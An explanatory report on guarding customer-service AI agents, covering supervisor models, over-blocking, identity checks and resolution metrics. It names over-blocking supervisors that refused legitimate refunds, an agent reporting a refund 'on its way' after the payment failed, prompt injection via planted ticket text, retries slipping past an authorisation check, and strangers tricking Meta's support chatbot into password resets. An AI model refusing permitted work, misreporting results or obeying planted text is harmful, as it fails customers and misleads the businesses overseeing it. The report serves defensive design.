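Kang and colleagues had three agents attempt each of 50 airline tasks four times. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks and carry it out in the other 26. Each agent's supervisor used the same model as the agent. For comparison, the researchers also tested ToolGuard, which checks tool calls with generated code. The table shows pass^4, the share of tasks an agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

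| Agent | Tasks | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | All 50 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| | 24 to refuse | 75% | 88% | 100% |
| | 26 to carry out | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 50 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| | 24 to refuse | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| | 26 to carry out | 50% | 19% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All 50 | 48% | 44% | 60% |
| | 24 to refuse | 75% | 79% | 100% |
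| | 26 to carry out | 23% | 12% | 23% |

PolicyGuard raised every agent's overall score, mainly by stopping actions the agent should have refused. It did little for legitimate requests. Even with the guard, GPT-5.4 failed four out of five of them at least once in four attempts. The two results should be read separately because an agent that refused every request could score up to 48% overall, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored without a guard.

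ToolGuard shows the danger of too much blocking. It stopped 71–79% of all write calls, compared with 37–58% for PolicyGuard. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of legitimate tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 13 to 5. ToolGuard's fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly, while PolicyGuard's named the missing step. The comparison may be unfair to ToolGuard because its design allows checks to use the chat history, but the published checks that Kang and colleagues ran couldn't use it.

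To test whether the benefit came from reading the conversation, the researchers hid it from a version of the supervisor that had no checklist. The supervisor could still read the policy and the tool results, but no legitimate task succeeded in 104 runs, compared with 26% when it could also read the conversation. Without the conversation, it could find no evidence that any customer had agreed to anything.

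Asking the agent to check its own work helped less than using a separate supervisor. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own write calls using the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% for the supervisor. The gap between the two methods is four tasks in a test of one model, but it suggests that a separate reviewer can help even if it is the same model.

Across the three agents, PolicyGuard improved the pass^4 result in 20 cases and worsened it in five. This would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003), although the p-value somewhat overstates the certainty because each agent faced the same 50 tasks. On requests the agents should refuse, all 13 changes were improvements. On requests they should carry out, seven results improved and five worsened, which is no evidence of an effect. The results for single models are imprecise. GPT-5.4's gain of 12 points has a 95% interval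 of 2 to 24 points, and the interval for Gemini's gain starts at zero. For Claude, the researchers ran four more trials and found a gain of 4 points in average success, with an interval of 0.5 to 7.5 points.

The gains also nearly disappeared outside the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4, pass^4 rose by only one task in each of the other two domains, from 59.6% to 60.5% of 114 retail tasks and from 19.3% to 20.2% of 114 telecom tasks.

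The supervisors made mistakes of their own. One supervisor accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, but the booking system rejected the card because its balance was too low. Gemini's supervisor blocked a change after the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because this wasn't the literal word "yes". The agent had completed that task in all four attempts without a guard, but completed it only once with the supervisor.

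The checklist was another source of error. When the researchers compared it with the airline's policy, they found that it omitted one requirement, covered eight only in part and gave the baggage allowance as three free bags instead of four.

### PolicyGuide: supervising the whole procedure

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change something, which may be too late. Suppose a customer's phone has no data connection. The agent should check the signal first, then the data settings, then roaming. If it starts with the wrong step, PolicyGuard may never run, because the customer, rather than the agent, makes the changes on their own device.

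*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore uses a supervisor that follows the procedure from the start. A language model first converts the policy into a map of steps and branches. After every customer message, the supervisor works out how far each request has got, finds the first incomplete step and gives the agent its next instruction. Ordinary code stores each request's position, so the supervisor doesn't have to reconstruct it each time.

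With GPT-5.4 as both agent and supervisor, average pass^4 across the three domains rose from 42% to 62%. The average hides large differences:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | Requirements that depend on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% | 2 of 43 |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% | 1 of 28 |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% | 27 of 50 |

PolicyGuide improved results most on the telecom tasks because telecom rules form long sequences. To collect an overdue bill, for example, the agent has to send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment and then check that the bill is marked as paid. In retail, most conditions can be checked in any order just before the call that changes the data, and PolicyGuide's gain there was too small to distinguish from chance. Its 4-point lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks was also within the margin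 of error.

The map worked much better when combined with a supervisor. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent's pass^4 was 33% with the map in its own instructions, 35% with a supervisor that followed the written policy without the map, and 68% with both. The shoe shop's refund process has only a few steps, so the shop would probably gain less from such a map than a phone company would.

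On the telecom tasks, PolicyGuide may have made up for a weakness that a different set-up would have avoided. Without a guard, GPT-5.4 passed 38% of these tasks on a single attempt in this experiment, while LLM Stats lists a score of 98.9% for the same model. The difference probably comes from the set-up, such as how much reasoning the model did before replying.

Even with PolicyGuide, the agent sometimes solved the problem without following the procedure. In 160 telecom runs, it solved the problem 142 times but took every required step in the right order only 90 times. Without a guard, the figures were 79 and 28.

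PolicyGuide's final step, "authorization", is also easier to get past than its name suggests. It stops the first unauthorised write call after each customer message, advises the agent, and then lets further write calls through until the customer writes again. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry in 13 test cases, all 13 calls went through. The design lets an agent correct a mistake and carry on without being stopped repeatedly, but for payments the shop would still need a check that blocks every unauthorised call, including retries.

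Both supervisors did help against customers who lied. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had already approved their request, the agent refused correctly in all four attempts on 88% of tasks with PolicyGuard, compared with 75% without it. In a separate test with manipulative airline customers, attacks still succeeded in 12.5% of attempts with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide, compared with 20% without a guard.

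### Do two models make the same mistakes?

An agent and a supervisor from the same developer may have learned the same misconceptions, so a business might choose a supervisor from another developer to avoid this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this idea by having 15 models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true.

Two things determine how often both models accept a false claim: how often each is wrong, and how far their errors coincide. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

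p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent and the supervisor each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family, that would rise to 4.2%. Across families the correlation was 0.26, which would lower the figure to 3.3%. A supervisor from the same family that accepted only 5% of false claims would lower it further, to 2.9%.

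Mixing model families also brought little measured benefit. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. A business should therefore choose the supervisor that makes the fewest errors on its own test cases, even if it comes from the agent's developer.

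Other studies also found that models from different companies make overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore miss fewer errors but more often miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlate with those of a different kind of judging model. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much independent information as two, and the best single judge did better than the panel.

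These studies had models judge claims or grade answers, which is a different task from reviewing a refund request. PolicyGuard improved results even though each agent and its supervisor used the same model. One likely reason is that the supervisor had a narrower task and a checklist. An agent can fail to ask for confirmation while handling a complaint, and the same model may catch the omission when asked directly. It is less likely to catch an error that comes from misinterpreting the policy, because it may misinterpret it the same way.

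### Delay, cost and false alarms

PolicyGuard added roughly one to two US cents per conversation, depending on the model, but it also slowed the agent down. A typical check that let a tool call through took 8 seconds with GPT-5.4, 11 with Claude and 19 with Gemini. The average task took 13 to 45 seconds longer, including the extra conversation after a block. In a chat, the agent can write "one moment, please" during the wait, but a customer on the phone may hang up after 19 seconds of silence.

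A smaller supervisor, GPT-5.4 mini, cut the typical check to under 3 seconds but halved the gain in pass^4, from 12 points to 6. PolicyGuide is much more expensive. It ran seven to 12 times per conversation, cost 34 to 56 cents and made conversations more than five times as long, at three to four minutes each. That may be worthwhile for a technical fault that would otherwise take an employee half an hour, but not for a question about opening hours.

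Platforms can hide much of the delay by checking a reply while the agent is still producing it. ElevenLabs says its checks usually finish before the full reply is ready, and Sierra's supervisors also run in parallel, according to its *Confidence in every conversation*. This helps less with a refund, because the supervisor can't review the amount and the card until the agent has generated the tool call. The payment then has to wait until the check finishes, or the check comes too late to stop it.

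False alarms may be the bigger problem for a shop with mostly honest customers. Suppose ten out of 1,000 refund requests break the policy. A supervisor that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would stop about 59 requests, about 50 of them legitimate. Customers will probably tolerate a block that only makes the agent ask one more question, but if each block sends the customer to staff, the shop has created about 50 unnecessary handoffs to prevent nine bad refunds.

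The airline tasks overstate how useful supervision would be in such a shop, because nearly half of them are requests the agent should refuse. PolicyGuard raised GPT-5.4's pass^4 by 25 points on those tasks but did not raise it on the rest. If only one request in 20 had to be refused, the same improvement would add little more than one point to the overall score. PolicyGuard could still pay for itself if the refunds it stopped were large.

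The shop can measure this before it lets a supervisor block anything. If the platform has an observing mode like Sierra's, the supervisor can record its verdicts for a few weeks while the existing code and staff keep control of refunds. Staff can then read the conversations it would have interrupted, along with a sample of those it would have let through. If most of the interruptions are cases like "Yes, I confirm", the shop should correct the supervisor's instructions before giving it control over payments.

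## How is the agent kept from acting for the wrong person?

Suppose a stranger finds the packing slip from someone else's parcel and uses the order number to ask the shoe shop for a refund. The shoes cost $120 and were delivered 12 days ago, and the stranger answers "yes, go ahead" when the agent asks for confirmation. If the shop looks up orders by number alone, its refund code and its supervisor model will probably both approve the request, because the order qualifies. The money goes back to the owner's card, so the stranger gains nothing from the refund, but they may learn the owner's name and address or persuade the agent to send a replacement pair somewhere else.

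Before a connected system carries out a write call, it has to establish who the customer is (authentication) and what the agent may do for that customer (authorisation). A shop can get one right and the other wrong. Its agent may correctly verify that a customer is Sarah but have access to every customer's orders. Or the agent may be able to reach only Sarah's orders, but do so for anyone who gives her name.

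### The Instagram case

Meta ran an AI-assisted support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts. From 17 April 2026 until Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, outsiders used the tool to reset the passwords of accounts they didn't own. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the hackers' claims coincided with takeovers of the Obama White House and Sephora accounts.

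In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check whether the email address someone supplied belonged to the account. The system therefore sent password-reset links to people who had no right to them. In a press report on the same events, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), Whittaker instead wrote that hackers had "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot.

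Both descriptions can be true because they concern different parts of the system. The chatbot took the request and passed it on, as it was meant to. Ordinary code was supposed to decide whether the person was entitled to the account, but it didn't. The person in the chat, though, dealt only with the chatbot, which received a false claim and acted on it. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* combines the two views, saying the AI did what people asked, but "for the wrong person".

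Each description can also mislead. Meta's covers only one part of a system that, as a whole, gave strangers access to other people's accounts. The press version suggests that a more suspicious model would have solved the problem, but a model can't reliably tell an owner who has lost an old email address from a thief posing as that owner, because both may write the same message.

A deterministic check that compared the email address with the one on file would have stopped the loss, regardless of what the customer or the model wrote. Meta promised to fix this check before relaunching the tool. A safer design would leave the email field out of the tool call, so that the system could send links only to the stored address. Owners who had lost access to that address would then need a slower route, probably through staff. Meta wrote that intruders could log in only to accounts whose owners hadn't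 enabled two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

The filing's total averages roughly 450 accounts a day over the six weeks. A single test with an address that wasn't on file could have revealed the fault before launch, and a monitor that counted links sent to unfamiliar addresses could have revealed it soon afterwards. The total may be somewhat too high. Whittaker wrote "at least 20,225", but Meta called its count for Nebraska an upper bound because some owners may have logged in legitimately.

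The equivalent fault in the shoe shop would be a refund tool that accepts any destination card the agent enters.

### Proving who the customer is

On WhatsApp, the shop can start with the customer's phone number, which Meta's platform can insert into the order lookup. The number links the message to a WhatsApp account, but it doesn't show who is holding the phone. It also doesn't help find an order placed under a different number.

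The shop can use the customer's existing login on its website. Its server gives the chat software a signed token, a short piece of data that names the customer and carries a signature only holders of a secret key can produce. Zendesk accepts these tokens as proof of a customer's identity. Intercom's Fin also uses them, then keeps the customer verified with a browser cookie that lasts seven days by default. Seven days is convenient for delivery questions but rather long for refunds, because anyone who opens the same laptop during that week may count as the customer.

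Sher explains in *Secure Data connectors with One-Time Passcode* that Fin can email a one-time code to a customer who hasn't logged in and hold back a data connector until the customer enters it. A correct code opens a 30-minute verified session, according to Dara K in *Fin + Data Connectors*, an answer on Intercom's user forum. Fin doesn't yet support these codes in its procedures for phone calls, so a shop that takes refund requests by phone would need another way to verify callers.

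Salesforce's *Learn About Authentication for Topics and Actions* describes a similar set-up. The agent asks for an email address, sends a code to it, and can open the customer's support cases only if the code matches. The code proves only that the person can read that inbox, so the shop must also limit the conversation to orders placed with that address. If it accepted any order number after a correct code, the stranger with the packing slip could pass the check with their own email address, and the shop would repeat Instagram's mistake.

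### Limiting what the agent can reach

Once the shop has confirmed Sarah's identity, the agent should have access only to her records. With Shopify's *Customer Accounts MCP server*, for example, Sarah signs in and the agent receives an access token for her orders and account details. Shopify rejects requests without a valid token. If the agent gets a digit of the order number wrong, it should receive an error instead of another customer's order.

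Salesforce's platform can do something similar by filling in the customer's identity itself. In an example from Salesforce (2025), a filter hides booking actions until the agent has verified the customer, much like the gates in Agent Script. The platform then inserts the verified customer's ID into each booking, so the model can't book for anyone else. The shoe shop could protect its refund tool in the same way, and Salesforce's *Exercise 4* teaches developers to require verification before refunds.

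Salesforce leaves the business to decide which actions need a verified customer and to configure them. A shop could add a ready-made set of order actions and forget that step, and according to Sierra, a single misconfiguration exposed Gap. A second check outside the platform would reduce the risk. *Security model when using Fin with data connectors*, another discussion on Intercom's forum, recommends that the business's own server check that the requested user ID is allowed for the signed-in customer. The server shouldn't trust an ID just because the agent sent it.

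The agent's access to the shop's payment service needs limits too. Software logs in to the payment service Stripe with a key, which works like a password. For each type of data, the shop can set a key's access to "None", "Read" or "Write", according to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*. The shop could let the agent read charges and create refunds but give it no access to payouts, which move the shop's money out of Stripe. But a key that can refund Sarah can refund every other customer, so the shop still has to check that the order is Sarah's before the request reaches Stripe.

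Broad permissions also let honest mistakes through. In an example from AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, a customer wants a new delivery address on account 123, but the support ticket has the wrong number, so the agent changes account 132. The change goes through without an error because the agent has permission to change either account. AAIF suggests a permission that covers one change to one account and expires after use. For Sarah's shoes, it would let the agent refund one order once, so a repeated request would not cause a second payment.

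### Amount limits and fresh confirmation

The documentation for Meta's platform shows no field for the shop's $200 limit, but the shop can set the limit in Stripe if it takes payments there. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that can block a refund or hold it for a reviewer when the amount exceeds a threshold or when too many requests arrive within a given period. The shop can apply such a rule to refunds by agents and exempt those by staff.

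Stripe's *API keys* recommends tagging any key that an autonomous agent uses. By default, Stripe then holds every refund the agent requests. This is safe, but a shop that kept the default would need a person to review every refund for damaged shoes. It could instead hold only refunds above $200. Stripe allows one active rule for each type of action, but the rule can combine conditions, such as "above $200 or more than ten requests in an hour". The hourly limit addresses a fear that the analyst Rebecca Wettemann described to The Next Web. She said Salesforce's customers worry about an AI "running off in the middle of the night" and issuing refunds. Neither condition adds up a customer's refunds, so the shop still needs its own code for that.

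An owner who works alone can use these rules too, because Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate requester. A request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. Until someone approves it, the agent must tell the customer that the refund is waiting for approval, not that it is on its way.

The customer may have logged in several days before the refund goes out. For a $120 refund to the original card, a tap on the shop's confirmation button is probably enough, since even a mistaken refund would reach the person who paid. If Sarah wants the money on another card, the shop should send a new code to an address it had on file before the conversation began.

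Sometimes an employee has to confirm the refund too. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* covers agents that work through an employee's own login. The employee has to approve each refund in Stripe's dashboard within 24 hours, and the agent must then send the request again. But under the approval rules for agents' keys, Stripe completes an approved refund automatically. A developer who confuses the two processes could leave Sarah without her money or send the reviewer the same refund twice.

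### Why connectors concentrate risk

Logins and confirmations in the chat help only if requests go through the agent. Someone who steals a key to the connected system can send requests to it directly. Stripe warns that the thief can do anything the key allows, which may include issuing refunds and reading customer data. A platform that serves thousands of businesses may hold keys for all of them, so one break-in can affect them all.

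This happened to Salesloft, whose Drift chat software many companies had connected to Salesforce. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift access tokens to export large amounts of data from those companies' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's investigators (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the companies had authorised the application that the tokens belonged to.

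Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The investigators then found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

The internet company Cloudflare, which used Drift to let website visitors get in touch, was one of hundreds of victims. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder took the text of its support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, six days before anyone notified the company. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into their cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of those tokens and replaced them all.

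Better instructions or a supervisor model wouldn't have helped, because the intruder didn't need to talk to a chatbot. Limits on the connection could have reduced the damage. For example, software that passes on visitors' questions may need to create support cases, but it probably doesn't need to export all existing ones. Cloudflare recommends giving connected software as little access as possible, restricting where it can connect from, replacing keys regularly and watching for large exports. It now replaces the keys for its own connected services every week.

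The shoe shop could set Stripe to accept its refund key only from known servers. If a thief got past that, the $200 rule in Stripe would still apply, but the gates in the agent's script would not, because the thief's requests would bypass the script. Tokens limited to one customer, like Shopify's, also reduce the damage from a single theft, though an intruder who copied all of a platform's tokens would still have access to many accounts.

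### Text from tickets, emails and web pages

An outsider may be able to misdirect the agent without stealing a key if the agent obeys text it finds in connected systems. A support ticket may contain a forwarded email, and a web page may include comments from strangers. A customer could type "refund approved by manager" in an order note at checkout, and the model may treat it as approval.

The shop should treat such text as information and never as permission. OpenAI's Model Spec has the same rule, but a model may not always follow its developer's rules. Adding a warning to the prompt isn't enough either. AAIF cites a controlled test by Shub Argha in which a warning cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. AAIF gives few details of the test, so a shop's agent might do better or worse, but a failure rate near a third would be far too high for payments.

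Platforms and their suppliers therefore add other protections. Sierra uses a supervisor to screen for manipulation. AAIF recommends recording who wrote each piece of stored text and when, and labelling whether the agent may rely on it to make a write call or only to help with an answer. Stripe advises businesses to review tool calls before they run and to be careful when they also connect an agent to other systems. For example, an agent that reads product reviews and issues refunds could send money because of something a stranger wrote. An agent that does only one of these is safer because it either can't move money or receives little text from strangers.

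The safest way to handle a refund is to make no part of it depend on such text. The shop's refund code takes the amount and the card from the payment details in the order record, and the confirmation from the customer's tap. A false note in a ticket can't redirect the money, though it may still change what the agent writes.

### When the customer sends an agent

Some customers now have AI agents that can read their email and contact businesses for them. If Sarah's agent asks for the refund, the shop also has to know whether Sarah authorised that request. This weakens some of the usual checks. A code sent by email proves access to Sarah's inbox, which her agent may also have, and her agent may be able to press the confirmation button. A sign-in like Shopify's works better, because Sarah grants the access herself. But her agent keeps that access even if it later reads an email with a hidden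 instruction and passes the instruction on as her request.

Joseph, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Agentic Conversation*, present A2X Guard, which Salesforce announced on 3 December 2026 for conversations between agents. They describe four problems that identity checks and filters for single messages can miss:

- A verified agent asks for something just outside its user's permissions, such as a co-signer's phone number.
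- A personal agent reads hidden instructions in an email or review and passes them on as the customer's wishes.
- An agent works towards a forbidden request in small steps, for instance by claiming a manager's approval and then citing a deadline.
- Businesses have different rules. One retailer may allow refunds of $500 without approval and another only $50, and a general safety model doesn't know either limit.

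The guard checks each message from a visiting agent before it reaches the business's systems. It scores the message on 17 kinds of risk, based on the message and any tool calls, the conversation so far and the business's plain-language policies. Depending on the thresholds the business has set, the guard then lets the message through, holds it for a person to review or blocks it.

Salesforce tested the guard on 391 conversations containing 5,212 messages and 1,608 policy violations. It gave the same conversations and rules to a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna.

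| | A2X Guard | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 75% | 79% |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2.3% | 33% |
| Time per message | 0.07 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The guard missed a quarter of the violations, so it can't replace the limits in the shop's payment system. Jev, a public model for making such decisions, caught slightly more violations but raised three to four times as many false alarms. These are all Salesforce's figures for its own product.

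The test conversations averaged 13 messages. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per message, about a quarter of harmless conversations of that length would contain at least one false alarm, if false alarms occurred independently. Violations were probably much more common in the test than they would be in an ordinary shop. If one message in 100 broke a rule, the guard would raise about 75 correct alarms and 228 false ones in 10,000 messages, compared with 79 and nearly 3,300 for GPT-6 Luna. The shop can adjust each of the guard's checks, so it could be strict about refund limits and lenient about visiting agents that go off topic.

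## What do platforms measure in live conversations, and what do the figures show?

Once the shoe shop opens its agent to every customer, its staff can read only a small share of the conversations and rely on the platform's figures for the rest. Suppose the dashboard shows 1,000 conversations last week, 80% of them without a handoff, and a 99% success rate for the refund tool. These figures could all be accurate even if the agent had paid 40 refunds after the 30-day limit.

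### What the dashboards report

Meta's developer platform reports how many conversations the agent replied in, how many messages and tokens the business pays for, and how often each tool returned an error or timed out. It also provides traces, step-by-step records of what the agent sent to each tool and what came back. According to the data formats 360dialog publishes, the live figures don't cover resolution, customer satisfaction or policy breaches. A judging model scores conversations from 1 to 5, but only simulated ones.

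Some of these figures are easy to misread. A tool's success rate is the share of calls that returned without an error, so a $1,200 refund for a $120 pair of shoes counts as a success if the payment system accepts it. If the payment system rejects the refund as too large, the call probably counts as an error, even though the guardrail worked. The handoff figure covers only conversations currently waiting for a staff reply, whatever dates the shop enters, so it could be zero on a day with 500 handoffs if staff reply quickly.

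360dialog warns that usage caps and invoices are based on different token counts. The cap applies to every token the agent consumes, while Meta bills for an adjusted number that can be lower. The agent may therefore reach its cap and stop replying before the bill reaches the amount the shop intended to spend.

For the ready-made agent, Meta Business Suite shows the number of conversations, the number of customers who seem ready to buy, and the containment rate, which is the share of conversations not handed off to a person. Social Media Today reported in July 2026 that a conversation counts as new if it resumes after 24 hours of silence. A customer who asks about the same missing refund on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and gives up each time, could therefore add three contained conversations.

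Salesforce reports how many sessions end without escalation (deflection), how many escalate and how many customers abandon, according to its *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*. Salesforce concedes that these rates are indirect signals, because a session in which the customer types "thank you" may count as a deflection even if the agent didn't solve the problem. It also offers step-by-step records of each session and uses a model to group similar requests, which could show the shop that its agent handles refund requests worse than delivery questions. The usage analytics are on by default, but the audit trail is optional, according to *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering*. A business that may have to explain a refund months later should turn on the audit trail before launch.

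Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists more than 25 charts and measures in Intercom's standard report on its agent Fin. They include resolutions, escalations, billable outcomes and a customer experience score from 1 to 5, with reasons for the score. Intercom has removed the charts of customer satisfaction ratings from the standard report, but a business can add them back. The list has no measure of policy breaches.

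### When does a conversation count as resolved?

A customer who stops replying may have got what she needed or may have given up. Platforms differ in how they treat this silence, and Zendesk acknowledges in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* that definitions of resolution vary "wildly" across the market.

| Measure | What counts | If the customer stops replying |
|---|---|---|
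| Meta Business Suite: containment | The agent handles the whole conversation without a handoff | Apparently counts |
| Salesforce: deflection | The session ends without escalation | May count as abandoned instead, after two hours by default |
| Intercom: assumed resolution | The customer leaves after an answer without asking for a person or giving negative feedback | Counts |
| Intercom: confirmed resolution | The customer gives positive feedback after the last answer | Doesn't count |
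| Zendesk: contained resolution | The agent handles a meaningful request without staff or follow-up | Counts |
| Zendesk: verified resolution | Further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory | Counts if a model judges that the agent solved the problem |

Suppose the shop's 1,000 conversations went like this (the numbers are invented):

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
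| The customer wrote that the problem was solved | 300 |
| The customer got the right answer or refund and stopped replying | 250 |
| The customer got a useless answer and gave up | 150 |
| The customer wrote "hi" and never asked anything | 100 |
| The agent handed the conversation to staff | 200 |

The agent solved the problem in 550 of 1,000 conversations, or 55%. A platform that counted every conversation without a handoff as solved would report 80%. One that counted every customer who left without complaint after an answer would report 70%, and one that required the customer's confirmation would report 30%. A platform can also change its result by excluding some conversations. Leaving out the 100 customers who only wrote "hi" would raise the 70% to 78%.

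Zendesk made such a change on 18 May 2026, when its automated resolution rate began to count contained resolutions as well as verified ones. If Zendesk's model sorted the shop's conversations perfectly, the reported rate would rise from 55% to 70% with no change in the agent. Zendesk (2026) told customers to expect an increase and reclassified up to two years of past conversations. The trend line is therefore consistent, but it no longer matches reports saved before the change.

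Verifying that the agent satisfied a request is a stricter test than checking that the customer stopped replying, but it has limits. In Zendesk's advanced agents, a model reads the text of the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfied the request. For chats, it does this two hours after the first message by default, according to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. If the agent wrote "your refund is on its way" but the payment failed, the conversation could still pass. The customer would probably notice the missing money days later, after Zendesk had counted the case as resolved. Zendesk doesn't give an error rate for the model's check.

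Some of Intercom's customers have disputed the resolutions it credits to Fin. The undated forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* describes 40 tickets, of which Intercom marked 16 as resolved by Fin. The business checked and found that Fin hadn't solved nine of the 16, which lowers the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. (The post says 12.5%, apparently by mistake.) The post attributes the overcount to Intercom crediting Fin even when an employee replies after it. In February 2025, another Intercom customer, bosbeest, described a similar problem. Staff corrected a wrong answer before the person being helped could ask for a human, and Intercom counted an assumed resolution. Two complaints don't show how common the error is, and Intercom may have changed its rules since.

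Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* uses a stricter definition, which requires the agent to confirm the result with the customer. Intercom reported in 2026 that Fin's average resolution rate across more than 7,000 customer teams had reached 67%. To interpret that figure, the shoe shop would need to know how many of the resolutions were assumed and what customers had asked. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that an agent that resolves 85% of password resets may be less capable than one that resolves 65% of all requests.

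### Paying for each resolved case

The definition matters more when it determines what the business pays. Under outcome-based pricing, the supplier charges when its agent achieves an agreed result. Sierra offers this model, and Zendesk bills for verified resolutions but not for contained ones. In *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, the investment-research firm Sacra puts typical prices at $0.99 to $1.50 per resolution, compared with roughly $10 to $15 for a case that staff handle. Meta's developer platform instead charges $2.00 per million tokens, according to 360dialog, so Meta earns more from longer conversations, whether or not they help the customer.

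Supporters argue that outcome-based pricing gives the supplier a reason to improve the agent, since a useless answer earns nothing. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* takes this view of Zendesk's verified resolutions. The pricing could also discourage unnecessary handoffs to staff. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks agents' tool calls against written policies, includes three customer-service domains from τ²-bench. In those domains, the most common forbidden action was transferring a customer to staff when, under the policy, the agent should have handled the request.

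The worry is that the supplier earns money for closing a conversation, whatever the reason. At $0.99 per case, the shop in the example would pay $693 if silence counted as a resolution and $544.50 if only solved problems did. The extra $148.50 would come from the 150 customers who gave up. The shop might not notice, because those customers, like the ones whose problems were solved, don't take up staff time. According to another participant in bosbeest's forum discussion, Intercom cancels the charge if the same customer talks to staff within 24 hours, but the charge stands if the customer never comes back.

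Payment by resolution can also reward breaches of policy. A customer who gets a refund on day 45 is likely to write "thank you", and a model that reads only the conversation could verify the case as resolved. The shop would then pay $0.99 for the resolution, on top of the $120 the mistake had cost it. In the earlier comparison of real and simulated customers, people often judged failed conversations successful, so a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules.

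Some contracts weaken these incentives. Intercom also charges for a "procedure handoff", in which Fin follows a set process and then passes the case on. Intercom therefore has less reason to keep customers from reaching staff, but a billable outcome isn't necessarily a solved problem. BTW Media's *Intercom's AI support test is the resolution customers accept* calls outcome pricing a useful discipline but advises buyers to check what counts as an outcome, which conversations the figures exclude and how often customers return unhappy.

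These arguments are about incentives, and neither the forum complaints nor the suppliers' success rates show how the pricing changes an agent's behaviour. The shop could look for evidence by tracking how many customers with a "resolved" case contact it again about the same order within two weeks. If both resolutions and repeat contacts rose after a change of contract, the supplier would probably be closing more cases without solving more problems.

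### Monitors that review every conversation

Sierra's monitors review every conversation, whereas traditional quality teams read a small sample or search for keywords. By default, the monitors check whether the agent was coherent, avoided repetition, kept to verified facts and used the right tone. A business can add criteria in plain language, and each flag links to the transcript.

An agent that paid a late refund could still pass all four default checks if it was polite and coherent. To catch this, the shop would need to add a monitor for its refund rule and give it the order's delivery date as well as the conversation. Sierra doesn't publish figures on how often its monitors are right.

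In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe in detail how such a monitor can work. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a model to extract checkable rules from an agent's instructions and tool list, and to predict the steps that the customer's request requires. Other model calls score the trace against these rules and steps, and the tool combines the scores into a total out of 100. Sharma and colleagues ran it on 424 conversations from τ²-bench.

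In one of them, a customer with seven flight bookings asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85. AgentPex flagged four places where the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, against its instructions. It also flagged remarks such as the comment that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and the agent's failure to look up the bookings again after cancelling them.

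Those flags differ greatly in importance. The missing lookup deserves attention because a failed cancellation could cost the customer a lot of money, though the requirement for it came from the model's predicted plan. The remark about the itinerary is harmless. A business that weighted every broken rule equally could fill its dashboard with comments about wording and overlook a bad refund.

A monitor can read the whole conversation and still lack facts it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines actions that look normal but break a policy because of a fact outside the text available to the agent, such as who a recipient really is. If a shop bars refunds to accounts under investigation for fraud, and only the payment system records the investigation, a prohibited refund will look fine in the transcript. A monitor that scores one conversation at a time also can't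 add up a customer's refunds across several chats. *Compositional Policy Violations* calls this type of failure a "cumulative sum violation".

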